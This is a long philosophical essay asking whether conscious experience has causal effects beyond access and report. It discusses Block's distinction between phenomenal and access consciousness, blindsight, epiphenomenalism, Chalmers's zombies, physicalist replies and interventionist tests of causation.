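# The causal role of conscious experience beyond access and report

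## Experience, access, report and the claim to be tested

Conscious experience is the felt side of mental life, such as the taste of coffee, the throb of a toothache or the look of a red wall. Brains also do a great deal without it. People respond to words they never noticed seeing, and they solve problems through thinking they were not aware of doing. It is therefore an open question in philosophy and neuroscience whether consciously seeing, feeling or thinking something has any effects that the same processing would not have had without the experience.

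On the common-sense view, experience affects much of what people do. They eat what tastes good and avoid company that bores them, and *The value of consciousness* argues from such facts that how things feel largely determines how people act. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in the essay *Phenomenal consciousness*, thought experience was "among the chronically unemployed", because as far as anybody knows people could do everything they do just as well without it. Some of this disagreement is about the facts, and some arises because the word "consciousness" refers to several things with different effects.

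Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished experience from access with an example. A woman is deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill digs up the street outside. At noon she suddenly realises that the drill is there and has been deafening for some time. On Block's account, she had experienced the noise all along, and at noon she gained access to it, meaning she could use it to decide to shut the window or work out why the traffic had stopped.

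Hearing the noise is an example of phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience, because there is something it is like for her to be in that state. Block admits that this is hardly a definition. He thinks we can only point to examples, such as seeing, smelling and being in pain, and he also includes thoughts, desires and emotions. The content of a mental state is what it represents, for example that there is a drill outside. Access consciousness, or access, means that a content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.

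The example rests on introspection, as Block concedes, and a sceptic can resist it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) points out that philosophers usually define access as accessibility, so a content counts if the person could draw on it, even if she never does. By that standard the noise may have been accessible all morning, since the hearer would have noticed it with a moment's attention. The case would then show experience without attention, but perhaps not experience without access. Even so, how the drill sounds is conceptually distinct from what the hearer is in a position to do about it.

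Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, define access by what a person can report, and reject the idea of an experience cut off from every function. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* takes a middle position, holding that access builds on experience, so signs of access in an animal are evidence of experience, but that experience might also occur without access. Block himself insists that the two interact. Attending to a shirt collar changes how it feels, so an experimenter who alters access will often alter experience as well.

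Report is narrower than access. It is an overt sign, such as a word or a button press, of what a subject experienced. The woman may have full access to the noise without reporting it, and Block treats speech as the least important mark of access because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access too. Reports are still the main evidence about other people's experience, so it is easy to mistake the effects of reporting for the effects of experiencing. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) cites experiments without reports in which some activity at the front of the brain was associated more with introspection and action than with the change in what the subject saw. Removing the button press doesn't remove access, though, because a subject who silently sees a face can still go on to think about it.

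Block also gives the drill story a different ending, in which the woman realises at noon that she has been *hearing* a noise. She now has a thought about her own mind as well as one about the street. This is self-monitoring, in which a system tracks its own states and processes and can use that information to correct or direct them. Psychologists call it metacognition when it involves judging or controlling one's own mental processes, for example judging how confident one is in a decision. Block distinguishes all of this from experience. A laptop scans its own internal states and nobody supposes that it feels anything, and dogs and babies may have no concept of themselves and still feel pain.

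### What being conscious adds to a state

"Conscious" can describe a whole creature or one of its mental states. A creature is conscious when it is awake and responsive, and nobody doubts that this is useful. But the philosopher David Rosenthal (2008) stresses in *Consciousness and its function* that a person who is wide awake has many thoughts, desires and perceptions that are not conscious. The benefits of being awake therefore show nothing about the benefits of state consciousness, the term Rosenthal and others use for a particular mental state's being conscious.

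The slip is tempting when interpreting epileptic seizures. Block recounts the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's observations of patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, mechanically and reportedly without any consciousness. The philosopher John Searle concluded from these cases that consciousness promotes flexible and creative behaviour. But a seizure takes away far more than the conscious character of one perception, so the cases bear mainly on what difference it makes for a person to be conscious.

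Even when the question is limited to single mental states, Rosenthal thinks we must set aside the effects a state would have anyway before we can say what its being conscious adds. If a man wants water, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there, the contents of his desire and belief explain why he goes. Rosenthal argues that the desire and belief would have much the same effects if neither were conscious. He thinks we would need to separate out these effects even if every mental state were conscious, because states have many other properties with effects of their own.

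Isolating what experience itself does requires also subtracting whatever the state does by being available to reasoning and speech. Rosenthal does not make this subtraction. He asks what a person's awareness of a state adds, and he limits his argument to thoughts, desires and intentions, leaving out perception.

Rosenthal also distinguishes having some causal impact from having a useful function. He concludes that the conscious character of thoughts and desires has no significant function, yet he denies that this commits him to epiphenomenalism, the view that experience is caused by physical processes but has no physical effects. Conscious character might have effects that are too small, too varied or too neutral to benefit the organism consistently. In *Functions of Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2008) compares this to the thudding noise of a beating heart, which the heart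 does cause but which probably had nothing to do with why hearts evolved.

A state's causal role consists of its causes and effects, whether or not they are useful, while a function is an effect that benefits the organism and may explain why the trait exists. But Shepherd and Bayne, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, call any causal contribution to a psychological capacity a function. Experience could therefore have a function in their sense but not in Rosenthal's.

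### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, typically leaves a person blind in part of the visual field. If an experimenter flashes a vertical line there and asks what the patient saw, the patient says "nothing". Yet some patients are reliably right when asked to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal. They can also guess where a stimulus is or how it moves, and can shape a hand to grasp an object they say they cannot see. Researchers call this blindsight. One man with damage on both sides of the brain, blind across the whole visual field, walked down a corridor around obstacles he said he could not see.

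The guesses can be as accurate as ordinary sight. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and Chopra, 2026) describes tests on a patient known as GY. The experimenters made the stimuli in his normal field much fainter until he did about equally well on both sides. He was 76% correct in the normal field and 79% in the blind one, but he reported seeing the stimulus on 43% of trials in the normal field and only 3% in the blind field.

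These patients cannot readily use the information. The psychologist Anthony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field, though Block grants him some poetic licence here, since such a patient probably couldn't make out a glass. The patient also cannot reason from the fact that the line is vertical until he has heard his own guess and believed it. Block therefore does not count the guesses as access, and he objects to inferring a function of experience directly from a condition in which access is missing too. Some researchers doubt that experience is missing at all, and suspect that patients see faintly but are reluctant to call it seeing.

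### Three versions of the claim

The claim to be tested is that having an experience causes something, apart from the effects of access, that unconscious processing could not. Versions of the claim differ on whether this effect is flexible control, self-monitoring, or further internal states.

Thorat and Chopra make the test usable by asking whether awareness of some content changes whether, or how well, a given process can use it. The comparison is fair only if the subject has equally good information with and without awareness. Experimenters usually make a word invisible by flashing it briefly between other patterns, a technique called masking, which tends to weaken the signal as well as hide it. If a masked word has less effect than a visible one, the weaker signal may be the whole reason. Finding no difference is also informative, provided the process has been shown to run without awareness.

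Even a fair comparison can mislead about causes. Rosenthal notes that whatever produces a behaviour may also make the accompanying state conscious, so behaviour and consciousness could occur together even if neither caused the other.

On a strong reading, the "could not" in the claim means that a capacity cannot work without experience. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* sets out the usual reasoning for testing this: if a feature of an unseen stimulus affects behaviour, then consciousness of the stimulus is not necessary for processing that feature. The reasoning is sound, and one good demonstration of a capacity working without experience defeats the strong reading for that capacity. It doesn't defeat a weaker reading on which experience helps. People can judge a friend's mood over the telephone, but seeing the face often makes the judgement quicker and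 finer. Shepherd and Bayne argue that experience may likewise enhance, or inhibit, a capacity that also works without it. Judging by how much the brain does unconsciously, the weaker reading is more likely to be true.

In the version about flexible control, experience lets a person use information for new purposes, against habit or under an unfamiliar rule, whereas unconscious information can only influence behaviour in fixed ways. Evidence that equally informative seen and unseen stimuli differ in this way would support it. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* reports that masked words influenced decisions that used their meaning directly, and decisions that combined it with visible context, but had no reliably detectable effect when the decision took an additional step of reasoning. This result is only suggestive, because the data don't establish a sharp boundary and masking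 can weaken a signal. It would count against this version if people could use unseen information under a new rule as well as they use seen information. So would evidence for Rosenthal's alternative, in which flexible thinking brings awareness with it but the awareness adds nothing useful.

This version of the claim has a problem that affects the others less. "Access" means availability for reasoning and rational control, which is close to flexible control. If a seen stimulus supports flexible control, that may therefore show only that access does what it is defined to do. To attribute the effect to experience, researchers would have to show a difference between cases with equal access, which is far harder to arrange than equal accuracy.

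The self-monitoring version holds that experience allows people to track and correct their own mental processes. A blindsight patient would provide evidence for it if his answers were equally accurate whether or not he consciously saw the stimulus, but he could tell the right ones from the wrong ones only when he did see it. Evidence against it would be people who reliably corrected errors they were unaware of making, or whose confidence tracked their accuracy equally well for things they did not consciously see. Rosenthal doubts that much adjustment of thought needs a monitor, since the relative strength of conflicting desires can determine which one prevails.

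Definitions can also decide the result of this test in advance. If introspection means reporting one's conscious experiences, then it requires experience by definition. Seth, following the philosopher Fred Dretske, points out that this makes experience part of what introspection is and does not show that experience is a cause. The direction of causation also needs checking, because monitoring a state may be what makes it conscious.

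The remaining version is that an experience can produce other internal states, such as desires, emotions, memories or further experiences, whether or not any action or report follows. The pain of a dental drill, for instance, might make a person dread the next appointment. This version would gain support if, with information and access equal, a stimulus left people with different desires or emotions when it was felt than when it was not. It would lose support if unfelt stimuli left the same likes and fears, or if one brain process turned out to produce both the pain and the dread.

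Everyday examples do not help much here. People eat honey because they like it, but the body's response to sugar might produce both the liking and the pleasant taste. Observers cannot see dread or desire directly, so researchers must detect them through reports and behaviour, and those measurements also involve access.

### What three theories imply

Three theories of consciousness are relevant to these versions. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues extended it to the brain. On this theory, a content is conscious when it enters a network that makes it available to memory, attention, evaluation and action together. If experience is nothing more than this availability, it supports flexible control only as access and has no further causal role.

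According to higher-order theories such as Rosenthal's, a mental state is conscious when the person represents herself as being in that state. In Rosenthal's version, the state has most of its effects through its content, whether or not the person has a thought about it, so being conscious adds little to those effects. On his view, a form of self-monitoring also produces consciousness instead of depending on it.

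Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory places visual experience in feedback loops within the sensory areas of the brain. These loops can run without their content reaching the workspace. This leaves the most room for the claim, because experience could have effects before access or without it. Shepherd and Bayne expect that in vision those effects would involve binding features such as colour and shape into a single object.

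## What it would take for experience to be a cause

Lamme's theory leaves room for experience to have effects of its own, but epiphenomenalists deny that any experience affects the brain or behaviour. If they are right, no experiment will find an effect of experience itself, so anyone designing an experiment has to consider their reasons.

### The case that experience causes nothing

The biologist T. H. Huxley gave the view its best-known image in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), where he compared an animal's consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which sounds while the engine works but has no influence on the machinery. He thought that changes in the brain cause sensations, but he saw no evidence that sensations cause changes in the brain. By his account, frogs walk, hop and swim as well without consciousness as with it. He thought the same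 reasoning held for people, and that the feeling of willing an act is only "the symbol of that state of the brain" which causes it.

Huxley's frogs show at most that swimming does not require consciousness. Consciousness might still help a frog that has it. His comparison of consciousness to a train whistle is also weaker than he needed, because whistles have physical effects, such as clearing people off the line, and on this view experience has none.

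William James replied to this kind of view in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Things that harm the body mostly hurt, and things that sustain it mostly feel good. James thought this match made sense if pain drives animals away from what damages them, because natural selection would then have eliminated animals that enjoyed being burned. If feelings do nothing, burns could just as well have felt delightful, and animals would still have avoided fire. An epiphenomenalist can answer that the laws connecting brain states with feelings happen to pair avoidance with pain. That answer is consistent but leaves the match unexplained, so I think James's argument is some evidence against Huxley, though it doesn't explain how a feeling could cause movement.

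The psychologist Max Velmans asks how people could consciously control processing they are not conscious of. Halligan and Oakley (2021), in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*, quote his example of speech. The tongue may change shape twelve times a second, and a minute of talk may involve 10,000 to 15,000 events in nerves and muscles, but speakers are normally aware only of the words that come out. Velmans also writes, however, that consciousness is central to human action from a first-person perspective.

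One can influence a mechanism without knowing how it works. A driver who knows nothing about engines still makes the car go faster by pressing the pedal. Velmans's example shows that awareness does not supply the details of articulation, but it does not show whether the thought that a speaker consciously wants to express affects the words.

A more general argument relies on the causal closure of the physical, the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used it to argue that mental causes are in danger of having nothing left to do. Mathieson (2024), in *Psychological Epiphenomenalism*, sets out reasoning of this kind as four claims that cannot all be true. Applied to a hand on a hot pan, they are:

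1. The pain is sufficient to make the hand pull back.
2. Activity in the nervous system at that moment is sufficient to make the hand pull back.
3. The pain is distinct from that activity.
4. If one thing is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct from it at the same moment is also sufficient for it.

Philosophers usually allow exceptions to the last claim, such as two bullets that reach the heart together. But it would be strange if every movement caused by pain had two complete causes in that way, so we have to reject at least one of the claims. Epiphenomenalists deny that the pain moves the hand. Identity theorists deny that the pain is distinct from the neural activity, while other physicalists reject the principle that one sufficient cause excludes another. Interactionist dualists think that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain, so neural activity alone is not sufficient to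 move the hand.

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, thinks interactionism offers less than it promises. Some of its defenders propose that the mind settles outcomes that quantum physics leaves to chance. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain making those choices at random should then behave noticeably worse than a real one, which he thinks is unlikely. His deeper objection applies even if physics had to recognise non-physical "psychons" that affect neurons. Scientists could describe all of those effects without mentioning that psychons feel anything, so the feeling would still play no part in the explanation.

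### Our own judgements about experience

Chalmers accepts causal closure and denies that experience is physical. He thinks laws of nature connect experience with brain processes, much as other basic laws connect one physical quantity with another. He does not call this view epiphenomenalism, because he leaves open whether experience has some subtle causal role. But he accepts that experience is irrelevant to explaining behaviour. A complete physical explanation of what someone does would neither mention experience nor imply that there was any.

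For most behaviour he finds this counterintuitive and no worse. To explain why a woman reaches for a book, it is enough that her visual system has registered it. The difficulty comes when she remarks on the intense purple she is experiencing, because the remark is behaviour too and has a physical explanation like the rest. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement. It arises from four claims:

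- The physical world is causally closed.
- Physical facts settle what people judge and say about consciousness.
- Physical facts do not logically guarantee that anyone is conscious.
- People know that they are conscious.

The first three claims together imply that we could fully explain why people judge themselves conscious without supposing that they are. If so, it is hard to see how people know that they are conscious. Astronomers correctly and reliably judge that there are stars partly because of the stars themselves. We can arguably explain belief in UFOs without any UFOs, and that belief may well be false. On Chalmers's view, our judgements about consciousness can likewise be explained without consciousness, even though it is the thing people are surest of. He thinks all four claims are probably true and that we should learn to live with the combination. Someone less convinced that experience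 is non-physical could reasonably take the paradox as a reason to doubt that it is.

The paradox also affects how to interpret experiments that rely on reports. An epiphenomenalist can say that reports track experience as a falling barometer tracks a coming storm. Low pressure causes both, and neither affects the other. Mathieson objects that researchers who ask people when they became aware of an intention rely on that awareness to produce the answer. Epiphenomenalists need evidence if they claim that an unconscious process produces the awareness and the answer separately. I doubt they could easily get it, because nobody can check an experience without making a judgement about it, in the way that people can check a barometer by looking at the weather.

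### Zombies

A philosophical zombie behaves just like a conscious person but experiences nothing. In Chalmers's version, it is also a perfect physical copy of that person. His zombie twin writes chapters on the mystery of consciousness and professes to love deep greens and purples. Chalmers argues that the description of such a twin contains no contradiction, but he does not think one could exist under the actual laws of nature. The twin's behaviour has a physical explanation, which also covers Chalmers's behaviour because the same physical processes occur in him.

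Zombies also figure in a more modest claim, conscious inessentialism, which Flanagan and Polger (1995) defend in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*. This is the view that any intelligent activity people do with consciousness could in principle go on without it. It does not imply epiphenomenalism, which is a view about what experience does in the creatures that have it. Block gives the example that some mousetraps have no spring, which does not show that the spring does nothing in the traps that have one. He makes the same point with a computer that runs on fluid.

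Daniel Dennett criticised Flanagan and Polger on this point. In *Zombies explained*, Polger (2000) replied that a theory can allow unconscious functional duplicates of conscious beings without making consciousness epiphenomenal. He traced Dennett's argument to a common mistake about functions. Flanagan and Polger had treated the possibility of zombies as a reason to ask what consciousness does, because if creatures could have been just as intelligent without it, its presence in actual animals needs explaining.

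The argument for epiphenomenalism therefore needs the stronger kind of zombie, one physically identical to a conscious person. Braddock, in *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, doubts that Chalmers has shown this kind to be possible. Chalmers supports it partly by imagining systems that might well lack experience, such as a silicon copy of himself or the people of China organised to work like a brain. Braddock agrees that they might, but they seem likely to lack it because they are made differently from a brain. That reason disappears once Chalmers replaces the silicon with neurons, and only someone who already thinks experience does nothing in a brain will find it equally plausible that the new copy lacks experience. Chalmers can still appeal to his conviction that the description is coherent, and he holds that his critics must find a contradiction in it. The argument then depends heavily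 on an intuition about zombies that not everyone shares.

Philosophers also disagree about whether zombies would talk as we do. Todd Moody argued that a planet of zombies would never invent words such as "dream", because they would have nothing for the words to describe. Flanagan and Polger suggest how they might. The zombies notice that some of them walk into trees, and start to call pointing one's light receptors the right way "seeing". Their speech centres stay active while they recharge at night, and in the morning they report the resulting stories as "dreams". Flanagan and Polger's argument requires only that this be possible, and they admit that it would be extremely unlikely. I think this admission helps Moody more than they allow. If unconscious creatures would probably not come to talk about experience, experience may well be part of the reason people do.

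### Would finding a function refute the zombie intuition?

The biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch and the philosophers Colin Allen and Adina Roskies think evidence could settle part of this dispute. In *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness* (2025), they discuss the "zombie hunch", the intuition that a creature could behave exactly like a conscious being and feel nothing. They argue that the hunch is false if felt qualities have any unique function. For example, if the painfulness of pain is necessary for learning to avoid the place where one got hurt, a zombie might pull away from a flame and shout, but it would not learn to stay away.

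This conditional is correct, but it is hard to see how ordinary experiments could establish the "if" part. If researchers found that people learn to avoid a place only after pains they consciously feel, a believer in physically identical zombies would reply that the neural process behind felt pain caused the learning, and that the zombie has the same process. A conscious inessentialist would point out that a robot could learn to avoid hot surfaces in some other way. To refute the first reply, the researchers would have to show that the feeling contributed something the neural process would not have contributed without it, which is what the two sides dispute.

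Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could seem to beg the question. They think that accepting the zombie argument would be giving up too soon, and they expect science to explain experience eventually, as it explained life without a vital spark. In *Pondering “consciousness”* (2025), Stevan Harnad objects that the contributors to the journal issue Fitch and colleagues introduce describe what goes along with feeling and mistake this for an explanation of why anything is felt. His objection is fair against the claim that finding a function would by itself refute the zombie hunch, but less fair against the search for functions. Someone who has independent grounds for thinking that experience is physical can treat a newly discovered function of the neural process as a function of the experience.

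### What the physicalist replies cost

Physicalists think experience is physical, or at least that physical facts determine all the facts about it. They disagree about how this lets experience cause things.

According to the identity theory, pain is a certain kind of neural activity. The neural activity moves the hand, so the pain does too, and there are no longer two competing causes. The main difficulty is explaining why pain and neural activity seem so different, and why no amount of knowledge about neurons appears to imply that anything hurts. Chalmers argues that if nobody can explain the identity, experience remains as irrelevant to explanations as before. The theory also makes it hard to see how an animal with a very different nervous system could feel the same pain. Flanagan and Polger call it chauvinistic to require the same nervous system for the same experience.

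Functionalists define pain by its causes and effects, roughly as the state that bodily damage usually produces and that produces avoidance and distress. Pain then has effects by definition. Chalmers objects that this changes the subject, because a list of causes and effects seems to leave out how pain feels. If the defining effects are just those of access, experience also has no causal role beyond access, a result Cohen and Dennett would welcome. But a functionalist could instead define an experience by a narrower set of effects. Mathieson (2024) suggests in *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion* that pain and pleasure motivate people because of how these states feel, and that access strengthens and widens those effects.

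Other physicalists say that neural activity realises experience, as the motion of molecules realises the temperature of a pan. Because different materials could realise the same experience, they do not identify it with any one kind of neural activity. They also reject the idea that a sufficient cause at a lower level rules out causes at a higher one. The pan's heat melts butter even though the motion of its molecules is enough to melt it, and programs can be causes even though circuits carry out every step. Chalmers accepts this for temperature and memory, because the lower-level facts imply the higher-level ones. Similarly, explaining a man's wish for female company by saying that he is male and unmarried does not make his being a bachelor irrelevant, since the first implies the second. Chalmers sees no such implication for experience. The realisation theorist must claim that brain and experience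 are necessarily connected, though nobody can yet derive the connection.

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar defends physicalism by suggesting that people are ignorant of some type of physical fact that matters for experience. If so, nobody who imagines a zombie has imagined a complete physical duplicate of a person, since nobody knows everything the duplicate would have to include. The suggestion is weakened by the fact that no one can say what the missing facts are. Mathieson concludes that researchers studying the effects of consciousness should stay neutral on whether it is physical. That seems sensible, provided they also say how their conclusions would change on each view.

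### Effects that depend on being experienced

Even if conscious states cause behaviour, their being conscious may make no difference to what they cause. *Phenomenality, conscious states, and consciousness inessentialism* (Akagi, 2019) distinguishes phenomenality, the property of being experienced, from the states that have it. Those states have many other properties, including chemical and electrical ones. A wheel works well because it is round, but a round plate would hold food just as well if it were square. One can likewise ask whether a conscious state produces an effect because it is experienced or because of its other properties.

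Akagi applies this to work by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson, who proposed that consciousness lets an animal's thinking draw on the condition of its body. In one of their studies, rodents ate food pellets and received lithium chloride, a drug that makes them ill and normally leads them to dislike the taste of the food. Rodents that also received ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, were less likely to develop this aversion. Ondansetron blocks receptors for serotonin, a chemical messenger, and affects the vagus nerve. Those changes might have prevented the learning whether or not the animals felt anything. The study is therefore evidence about states that are probably conscious, but it does not show that feeling sick contributed to the aversion.

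Jeffrey Gray's proposal faces a similar objection. Gray thought that pain arrives too late to make the hand pull away from a flame, but in time to make the person review the careless movement that put it there. He later described consciousness as a display on which the brain can compare information from different senses. Akagi objects that storing and comparing information would be enough for this, and that Gray never explains what the felt quality of the display adds.

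But it is possible to demand too much of those who claim that experience is a cause. Harnad has long challenged anyone who says consciousness gives an advantage to explain how that advantage would be lost if exactly the same mechanism ran unconsciously. Akagi tries the same challenge on the heartbeat. Some pumps, such as the Archimedes screw, move liquid without a beat. It does not follow that the rhythm of a mammal's heart is useless, because that heart moves blood by contracting rhythmically. Harnad's challenge also assumes that the same mechanism could run without experience, which is the point at issue. Unlike the heart's rhythm, the colour of the insulation on a computer's wires could change without affecting the computer. Akagi thinks nobody yet knows whether experience is more like the rhythm or the colour.

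### The interventionist test

To test whether one thing causes another, scientists change the first, keep other things the same, and see whether the second changes. On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail, this is close to what it means for one thing to cause another. By this test, experience causes behaviour if changing the experience, while holding fixed every other causal route to the behaviour, would change the behaviour.

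Mathieson recommends a related account, on which a cause makes a difference to whether its effect occurs. In the simplest version, the effect would occur if the cause did and would not occur otherwise. This is too strict for most of psychology, where causes seldom guarantee their effects, so he mentions a version in which the cause only has to make the effect more likely. That version suits experiments that count successes.

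Consider an invented case. Volunteers in a driving simulator sometimes hear a soft tone that warns of a hazard, and they succeed if they brake in time. Suppose researchers had a device that could remove the experience of the tone and still leave the information about the hazard just as available for reasoning, speech and action. Each condition has 400 trials. The direct effect of experience on success is then

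P(success | experience on, access fixed) − P(success | experience off, access fixed),

where P stands for probability. If the volunteers brake in time on 80% of trials in both conditions, the difference is zero and there is no sign of a direct effect. If they succeed on 80% with the experience and 65% without it, the estimated direct effect is 15 percentage points, or 320 successes against 260. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large with so many trials.

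A comparison that doesn't hold access fixed can overstate the effect of experience. Suppose a cruder device removed both the experience and the access, and success fell from 80% to 50%. Half of that 30-point drop would come from losing access, because people without the experience still succeeded 65% of the time when they had the information.

With 400 trials in each condition, equal scores would still be compatible with a true difference of about five points. Even a true difference of zero would rule out only a direct effect. Hearing the tone might still help people brake by making the information available to them, in which case experience would work through access.

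### Changing experience without changing the brain

No such device exists, and perhaps none could. A real one would have to alter the brain, for instance by quietening a group of cells. The change in those cells might then explain the missing 15 points. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it unavoidably changes other things that could affect the outcome. Mathieson concedes that consciousness may be extremely hard to change in isolation.

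The philosopher Michael Baumgartner turned this difficulty into an argument against mental causes. If an experience depends on its neural basis, nobody can change the experience without changing the basis. The basis also has its own effects on behaviour, by causal closure. So nobody can change the experience while holding every other route to behaviour fixed, and the experience therefore cannot be a cause on a strict reading of Woodward's account.

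Woodward replied that the rule about holding other things fixed applies only to factors that could in principle vary separately. Nobody tests whether heat melts butter by raising the temperature while keeping the motion of every molecule the same. A fair test of temperature lets the motion of the molecules change with it, and a fair test of experience should likewise let its neural basis change. Baumgartner answered that, under this relaxed rule, the same results would fit both the theory that the experience helps to cause the behaviour and the theory that its neural basis alone causes it.

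Woodward's reply seems right about temperature. Whether it carries over to experience depends on how experience is related to the brain. If neural activity is identical with experience or realises it, it makes no sense to ask for a change in one without the other, and the relaxed rule is appropriate. If Chalmers is right and a separate law of nature connects them, neural activity is more like the low pressure that causes both the barometer's fall and the storm. A test would then have to hold neural activity fixed while changing experience, which no available experiment can do.

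The 15-point result would therefore show only that a brain process accompanying experience improves performance in some way other than by providing access. An identity theorist could call this an effect of experience, while an epiphenomenalist would credit only the brain process. The 80% result in both conditions would be easier to agree about. If neither the experience nor the brain process improved performance once access was equal, experience would have no measurable direct effect on that task under either theory. So experiments can count against the claim on any view, but they support it only for people who already accept some form of physicalism or leave that possibility open.

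### Psychological scepticism and unclear causes

Many psychologists reach epiphenomenalism by a different argument. Halligan and Oakley argue from how much the brain does unconsciously, citing evidence such as blindsight, amnesia and hypnosis. In their model, unconscious systems do all the thinking and decide on all actions. They also compose a running personal story, which people can usefully share with others. Awareness accompanies this story but does not influence the thinking or the actions.

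Mathieson thinks that much scepticism of this kind depends on unclear ideas about causes. Causes normally have causes of their own, and a spark that starts a fire is still a cause even though somebody struck the match. Yet some researchers, including several discussing Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of intentions, argue that consciousness cannot cause an action if earlier brain activity caused the consciousness. Halligan and Oakley similarly argue that thoughts, as by-products of neural activity, have no effect on behaviour. They also compare the contents of awareness to digestion, which does not exist apart from the workings of the gut. But digestion does something for the body, so the comparison counts against their conclusion.

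They also infer too much from what unconscious processes can do. The psychologist Ran Hassin proposed that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious processes perform. Mathieson points out that even if this is true, unconscious processes may not always be the ones performing these functions, and may not perform them as well. A blindsight patient may avoid obstacles in a corridor, for example, but Mathieson expects him to do so more slowly and less flexibly than someone who sees them. Hassin himself denies that his principle supports epiphenomenalism.

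These criticisms remove several bad arguments for epiphenomenalism without showing that it is false. Mathieson tries to go further, using research on plans that specify when and where to act. One study looked at women who strongly intended to examine their breasts for lumps within the next month. All of those who had planned when and where to do it carried out the examination, compared with 53% of those who had only the general intention. He concludes that an intention has more influence on action when it is conscious in the access sense.

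The figures compare making a plan with not making one. Everyone who made a plan was conscious of it, so no group had an equally detailed but unconscious plan. Mathieson raises this objection to similar evidence elsewhere, distinguishing actions caused by an intention from actions caused by the person's consciousness of that intention. Even if he is right about the women's plans, the benefit he claims comes from access, and he leaves open whether experience adds anything.

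## Separating the effects of experience from the effects of access

Mathieson was careful to credit the benefit of conscious plans to access. Other researchers have credited similar benefits to experience, and Block wrote his 1995 paper mainly to expose the mistake in one popular argument for that view. The argument starts from blindsight, and Marcel, Flanagan and the philosopher Robert Van Gulick all gave versions of it.

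### Block's criticism of the blindsight argument

Flanagan replaces Marcel's glass of water with a fountain in the blind field, which the thirsty patient will not walk over to unless somebody presses him. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The patient does not experience anything in the blind field.
2. His brain still has some information about what is there, because he can guess correctly.
3. He cannot use this information to reason, to report what is there or to act on his own initiative.
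4. People who do experience an object can use information about it in all these ways.
5. So a function of experience is to make information available for reasoning, report and rational action.

Block accepts the patient's report that he experiences nothing, but still rejects the conclusion. The patient also lacks access, and that is enough to explain why he doesn't walk to the fountain. Information about the fountain never reaches the brain systems that control reasoning and deliberate action. Everyone can agree that access serves to deliver this information, because that is nearly what "access" means. The argument attributes this function to experience, which is an easy mistake when one word covers both. Baars used similar reasoning to defend eighteen separate functions of consciousness, arguing that distraction, masking, anaesthesia and the like disrupt them.

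The patient may still lack access because he lacks experience. Block calls this a bold hypothesis and sees no fallacy in it. But the lack of access might instead explain the lack of experience, or the brain damage might cause both separately, and the argument gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations. If the patient does see faintly, as some researchers suspect, the argument is weaker still, because he then lacks only access.

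Block finds the same confusion in what Searle wrote about Penfield's seizure patients. Penfield described people who could not plan or make new decisions, but he mentioned no loss of sensation. One patient threaded his way through a crowd, so he presumably saw the people he avoided. Searle described a "totally unconscious" patient who drove home, but he also wrote that a driver who was totally unconscious of the road would crash. These remarks are consistent only if "unconscious" means lacking access when applied to the patient and lacking experience when applied to the driver who would crash.

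A more general problem is that the effects of removing something may not reveal its function. In a story that Block borrows from the psychologist Tom Bever, Martians want to know what a drinking fountain in the Pentagon is for, so they vaporise it. Water spurts from the pipes, everybody comes out to look, and the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices. Brain damage can have similar side effects, so even an injury that removed only experience might not show what experience had been doing.

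### Super-blindsight and the water in the computer

Block still thinks the blindsight argument is right that experience and access are nearly always present or absent together. To show what an exception would be like, he imagines a patient with "super-blindsight". Ordinary blindsight patients guess only when someone offers them a few alternatives, but this one has learned to prompt himself. The knowledge that there is an X in his blind field pops into his mind, much as some people just know what time it is. He can reason from it and act on it, but he says he doesn't see the X. He would then have access to his visual system's information about the X without any visual experience of it.

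There seems to be no clear case of a patient who has access without experience. Block followed up several reports that training had produced something similar, but none held up. The patient GY sometimes knows that something has appeared in his blind field, but he seems to have some sort of sensation at those times. A monkey called Helen moved around as if she could see after losing almost all of her visual cortex, but the little that remained may have let her really see. If access could easily occur without experience, we might expect brain damage to produce a clear case occasionally.

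The psychologist Daniel Schacter's model offers one explanation. Specialised modules in the brain handle information such as faces, words and locations. They send their results to a system for phenomenal consciousness, which combines them and passes them to an executive system that controls reasoning, speech and deliberate action. In blindsight, damage cuts the path between the module for spatial information and the consciousness system. The executive system therefore receives no information that the line was vertical, but the module can still influence a forced guess because it also connects directly to the systems that produce responses.

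Patients with alexia who can read only letter by letter provide some evidence for a direct route of this kind. They often show some understanding of words flashed too briefly for them to read. In one study, they guessed better after seeing a word for a quarter of a second than after seeing it for two seconds. Block speculates that the longer exposure gives the executive system time to start spelling out the letters, which stops the module from controlling the answer. These findings are not evidence that experience is the gateway on the other route.

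Block sets out two alternatives that would also fit the patients' behaviour. In the first, information reaches the executive system and experience follows as a by-product with no role in controlling action. In the second, the executive system and the consciousness system are a single system. Experience might then do whatever that system does, or it might still be a by-product of its processing. Block has some evidence against a single system, because the solution to a hard problem can come to mind when the thinking that produced it was neither experienced nor accessible. He admits that this counts only against a version in which all high-level reasoning happens in the single system and everything in that system is experienced.

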